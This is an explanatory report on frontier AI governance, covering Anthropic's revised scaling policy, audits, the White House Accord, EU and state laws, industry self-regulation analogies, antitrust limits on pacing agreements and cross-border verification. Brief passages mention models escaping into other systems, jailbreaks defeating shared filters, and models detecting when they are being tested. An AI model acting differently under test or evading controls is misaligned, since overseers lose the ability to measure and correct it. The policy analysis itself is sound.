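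Anthropic gave three main reasons for rewriting its policy. The first is that tests often can't show whether a model has passed a threshold. In biology, its models pass most of the quick tests. Anthropic therefore can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The second reason is a political climate that favours competitiveness over regulation. The third is that one company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. RAND describes its top security level, level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

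Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, acknowledged that the biggest change was giving up the implied promise to pause whenever necessary to keep risks low. He defended the change partly by arguing that sufficient regulation looked unlikely. Supporters also argue that if admitting a model had passed a threshold meant a long pause, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to find the tests inconclusive. As the biology example shows, the tests often are inconclusive.

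Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind, formally keep the promise but use the escape clause, or openly drop the promise and offer more transparency instead. In their view, using the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to play down how much risk it was adding. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause very likely.

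They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because it would have required a sacrifice from Anthropic. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release won't get the same reaction. They also thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals. If the problem is collective action, by Anthropic's own logic it should push harder for regulation.

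In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old rules, but argues that it still broke promises people had relied on. In a second post with the same title, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also cites Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends to everyone, at least while it is ahead, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed.

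The complaint about trust concerns more than reputation, because version 3 relies on trust between companies more than version 2 did. Under "be careful if the others are", each developer needs to believe its rivals' promises, and a company that has withdrawn one promise is harder to believe when it makes another. But a promise that informed observers already doubted would not have reassured rivals much. Whether version 3.0 made cooperation harder depends on how many people had believed the old promise, and Williams and Freund say many appear to have thought it binding.

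Anthropic has a short record under the new policy. In February it set a non-binding goal of building an internal method that finds ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. This is some evidence that a non-binding plan can motivate a company, though Anthropic assessed its own result and the goal did not require it to slow down.

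The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, have since condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build its own successors, according to Techkoll. Anthropic has said that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to cover the pace of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on that pace by January 15, 2027.

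## Shared standards, audits and enforcement

With competitor clauses, each developer judges for itself how careful its rivals are. A common standard sets the same requirements for all of them, so a developer doesn't fall behind by taking a required precaution, as long as the others comply. If someone checks compliance, developers also learn more about one another than they could alone. The standard also sets a minimum, which matters most for weakest-link precautions such as weight security.

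### When information is enough and when penalties are needed

In the earlier example, an extra month of testing saves a developer 10 and costs it 3 in delayed sales. A developer that tests while its rival doesn't can expect to lose another 12 by falling behind. The table gives one developer's payoff, assuming the rival gains that 12.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 7 | −5 |
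| Developer skips the test | 12 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so information about the rival isn't enough to make a developer keep an agreement to test. The expected fine for breaking the agreement must exceed 5. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine itself must exceed 20.

Now suppose a developer that skips the test while its rival delays to run it gains only 4, because price competition between them passes the rest of the gain to customers. Testing is worth 7 if the rival also tests. In this assurance game, a developer will test if it thinks its rival is more than 62.5% likely to test, and a credible audit could persuade it of that without any fine.

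How persuasive an audit is depends on how hard it is to pass. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and 95% of careful developers pass.

| Careless developers that pass | Chance that a developer that passed is careful |
|---|---|
| 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |

If rivals expect careful developers to test and careless ones to skip testing, the easiest of these audits leaves rivals below the 62.5% they need, and the other two take them above it. Penalties are most needed for limits on speed and for expensive precautions that a rival can exploit. Agreement may be enough for a common incident report format, because developers have little reason to abandon it once others use it.

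### What the current rules require

The main rules differ in whom they cover and how much they can punish.

| Rules | Who is covered | Main requirements | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies that signed | Publish a safety framework, and stop if risk can't be kept below its limits | No designated inspector | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
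| California's SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | State officials, with protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly the same large developers | Similar to California's | A new state office | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditors and the companies' boards | None |

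None of these sets a maximum speed of development. The Seoul commitments and the EU's Code come closest, because companies that sign them promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, each company defines "unacceptable" for itself, and several have since weakened their promises to pause.

Signing the EU's Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets its legal duties under the AI Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model, impose fines, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for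 one violation.

California's law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It makes a large developer's published promises enforceable but lets the developer decide how demanding they are. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York's legislature first passed a bill that would also have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law follows California's approach.

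Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits as well as the transparency plans and incident reports now common in state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California adopted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors. An audit gives outsiders better evidence than a company's own account, though it doesn't impose a particular precaution.

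The rules are similar enough that one document can cover several of them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a governance framework explaining how it meets both California's law and the EU's Code. Congress is considering a national law, the FRONTIER Act, which would include internal risk management and independent evaluation.

### The White House Accord

The document that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They promised four layers of protection:

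- controls that monitor models during training and use, and stop them from getting into other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results and sees that problems are fixed.

Only the first layer is a precaution against the models themselves, and the other three check it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If one company intends its monitoring to catch 90% of dangerous actions and another intends to catch 40%, both could pass, even though the second would miss most of them.

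In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race. Gan also points out that the companies don't have to publish their audit results. A rival that knows only that an audit took place learns little about whether the company is careful.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. These deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they add no penalty.

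The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) records that 15 companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023 and that Apple joined them a year later. Companies kept those commitments unevenly. The new Accord, also a voluntary agreement with the White House, allows for its steps to become law at some point, and the state laws and the FRONTIER Act already contain some of them.

### Responsible Care, a standard without sanctions

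The chemical industry tried a similar approach after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters. In its early years, the programme had no outside audits or explicit penalties for members that fell short.

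Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used US government records of toxic releases from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each facility's releases with those expected from a facility of the same size in the same line of business, so that members would not look careless just because they made dirtier products.

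King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Companies chose whether to join, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

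The same two researchers found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about two thirds. An accident can injure a company's own workers and close its plant, while pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Members therefore had more reason to follow advice on accidents than on pollution, and may have needed only good advice and some encouragement. If AI companies behave the same way, a voluntary standard should do more to prevent failures that embarrass a developer or interrupt its work than to prevent harm to outsiders.

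### How nuclear operators inspected one another

American nuclear operators had more success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that operated a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends teams to each plant that include experienced staff from other companies' plants. The teams spend weeks watching how people work, and INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating. It also collects reports of faults and warns other plants that could have the same ones.

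Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could finish the whole industry, so each had a strong interest in its weakest member. INPO presented its ratings to the companies' chief executives when they met, which embarrassed those whose plants did badly. A company that still resisted faced three stronger kinds of pressure:

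- INPO could go over the managers' heads to the board.
- The industry's mutual insurer required membership and took the ratings into account when it set premiums.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, could close a plant.

The regulator closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant, with little effect. After the shutdown, it sent the owner's board a harsh assessment of the company's management, and the chairman and the president soon left. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

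Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after INPO's founding. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident.

Peer inspection is harder for AI developers than for nuclear operators. Most utilities in the 1980s had their own territories and could recover approved costs from their customers, so careful utilities didn't lose business to careless ones, and they had little to hide from one another. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see valuable trade secrets, which is one reason developers use outside evaluators instead. Nuclear inspectors also knew fairly well what good operation looked like, while AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe.

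The largest gap is in the consequences for a company that ignores an inspection. An AI developer can't lose essential insurance over a poor audit under the Accord, and no American regulator has a general power to close a laboratory as the nuclear regulator could close a plant. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the EU market comes closer to these sanctions, but a developer could still continue its research elsewhere.

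### Prescribing a method or a result

A standard can prescribe a method, such as a particular filter for dangerous requests, or a result, such as a limit on how often a model gives dangerous help. An inspector can quickly confirm that a required filter is switched on. But if every developer installs the same filter, one jailbreak may defeat them all. A required method can also become outdated, and a developer has little reason to look for a better one if the rules don't allow its use.

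A standard that requires a result lets developers choose different methods, but verifying the result can take a very large number of tests. Suppose a standard allows a safeguard to fail at most once in n attempts. If the true failure rate is exactly 1/n, the chance of no failures in N independent tests is (1 − 1/n)^N, or roughly e^(−N/n). To bring that chance down to 5%, a tester needs about 3n tests.

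| Highest failure rate allowed | Tests needed, if none fails |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3,000,000 |

Automated testers can send a model three million prompts, but they can't observe that many independent attempts by skilled attackers, or repeat an AI takeoff even a few hundred times to measure the chance of catastrophe. Calculating a failure rate from these tests also assumes that they resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

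The EU's Code combines the two approaches for security by setting a goal for protecting model weights and listing measures to achieve it. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal. Small developers can therefore follow the list, and any developer with a better method can use that method if it can justify the change. Regulators need enough expertise to recognise a bad justification.

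For the largest risks, a standard may have to require a written argument that a model is safe, which outsiders can challenge. The standard then doesn't have to prescribe a fixed method or require a measurement that no one can make. But this gives the reviewer a lot of discretion, so the result may depend on who the reviewer is and who pays for the review.

### Why standards can sink

A voluntary standard has to be acceptable to the companies that sign it. Suppose five developers would accept standards no higher than 9, 8, 7, 5 and 2. If everyone must agree, the standard can be at most 2. With a standard of 5, the fifth developer would not sign and would stay at the level of 1 it meets on its own, while the other four would be at 5, assuming they do only what the standard requires.

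| Standard | Members | Total effort | Lowest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 1 |

The stricter standard is much better for a precaution whose benefits add up, such as funding safety research. The weaker standard is better for a weakest-link precaution, such as weight security, because it raises the lowest effort from 1 to 2. A group that wants as many members as possible may therefore choose the weaker standard even for research.

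Two separate standards, a basic one for everybody and a stricter one for developers willing to go further, would avoid the conflict. But careful developers might treat the basic standard as sufficient. In the example, the developer that would have accepted 9 could save money by doing 2 and still describe itself as fully compliant.

A law can pass without the consent of the least willing company, but companies can still weaken it beforehand or help to write it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes how OpenAI offered a full federal framework in June 2026, just as Washington was looking for one. The proposal would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that democratic processes should make the important choices, and that the federal government has expertise and classified intelligence that no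 company can match. Both points are reasonable, and developers know a lot about their own models, but a leading company also has an interest in rules that match what it already does.

Even a standard written in good faith can favour incumbents. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. California and New York reduce this burden by applying most duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. That protects new competitors, but a small company can have a dangerous model before it has much revenue, especially if it has copied a larger company's. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would match the danger better, although someone would have to test the model to know whether the rules applied.

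### What competition law allows

Rivals that agree on a standard may break competition law, even if they mean well. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Holland & Knight's legal guide *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

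Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that engineers must not compete on price for work. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable.

Four subscribers to AI services made a similar case in September 2026, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, over an alleged agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they claim slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's essay on pacing the day it appeared. The subscribers are challenging the joint restraint that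 could make slowing down bearable for developers. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, which is the worst choice for a developer in a race.

The lawsuit is an allegation, and praising an essay is not obviously the same as making an agreement, but the suit may still make companies cautious. Amodei had anticipated the problem. His essay asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

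Officials have not been keen on an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

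Antitrust specialists mostly agree that companies don't need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about this in November. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition, since they have no particular expertise in doing so and might soon be asked to do the same for other social goals.

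In 2014 the two federal agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq suggests using that statement as a model for sharing model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. Discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of progress is much riskier, because these concern what companies will sell and when. Crowell & Moring think that even the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards could raise concerns.

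An existing law on joint research and standard-setting gives partial protection from antitrust liability. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to the activities it covers, and it can limit damages for activities that participants report to the government. Agency guidance would also help, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

The agreements that competition law most readily permits are mostly those that need only information to work. A joint limit on the speed of development needs penalties, and if companies imposed these themselves, the agreement would look even more like a cartel. A government can avoid this problem by imposing the limit itself, because a company that obeys a law is not agreeing with its rivals. Companies are generally allowed to lobby for such a law together. Developers could therefore slow down without an exemption from competition law, but only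 if a government wanted them to.

### Developers outside the agreement

The Accord refers to every company that trains and deploys frontier models, but only six signed it. Amazon and Microsoft didn't, and neither did any Chinese developer, so attackers can still use models that the Accord doesn't cover.

The EU's rules apply to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe, and being open-weight doesn't by itself exempt the most capable models from the duties on severe risks. A developer with many European customers has good reason to comply, but one that earns little there has less. A withdrawal order also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

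Governments could also put pressure on outsiders' suppliers by making safety a condition for buying advanced chips or renting computing power. This is harder to evade than a pledge, but it does little about existing models that can run on ordinary hardware. It also gives the excluded country a reason to build its own suppliers, after which the condition no longer works.

### Checking compliance across borders

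A domestic regulator can search an office or take a company to court, but countries have to agree on what each may inspect. Neither the United States nor China would gain much from a promise by the other that it couldn't check. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes of their discussions as modest.

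Large training runs are probably the easiest to check, because they need many advanced chips, a lot of electricity and months of work. Suppose a country declares 50 large data centres and secretly runs a banned training project in one of them for six months. If inspectors visit five at random each month, they have a 47% chance of visiting the one with the project during that time, and if they visit ten, a 74% chance. The chance is zero if the project is in a data centre that the country never declared, so inspectors also need to track chip sales and power use.

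They would also need to recognise the banned project. Chips that train a new model look much like chips that serve customers. Better algorithms can make a small project as effective as a large one used to be, so a limit on computing power would have to tighten over time to have the same effect.

Precautions differ in how easily foreigners can check them. Anyone with access to a model can test whether it refuses dangerous requests, but checking the security of its weights requires detailed knowledge of the defences, which is what a foreign thief would want. Inspectors from a third country could examine the defences and tell each side only whether they met the standard, but both sides would have to trust the inspectors and keep them from becoming targets.

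If the inspectors found a violation by a powerful state, no court could expect to collect a fine from it. The other side could impose trade sanctions or resume development. The threat to resume development can sustain pacing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if the violation is discovered before the cheating side gains a decisive lead, so annual inspections would be of little use against a project that takes six months.
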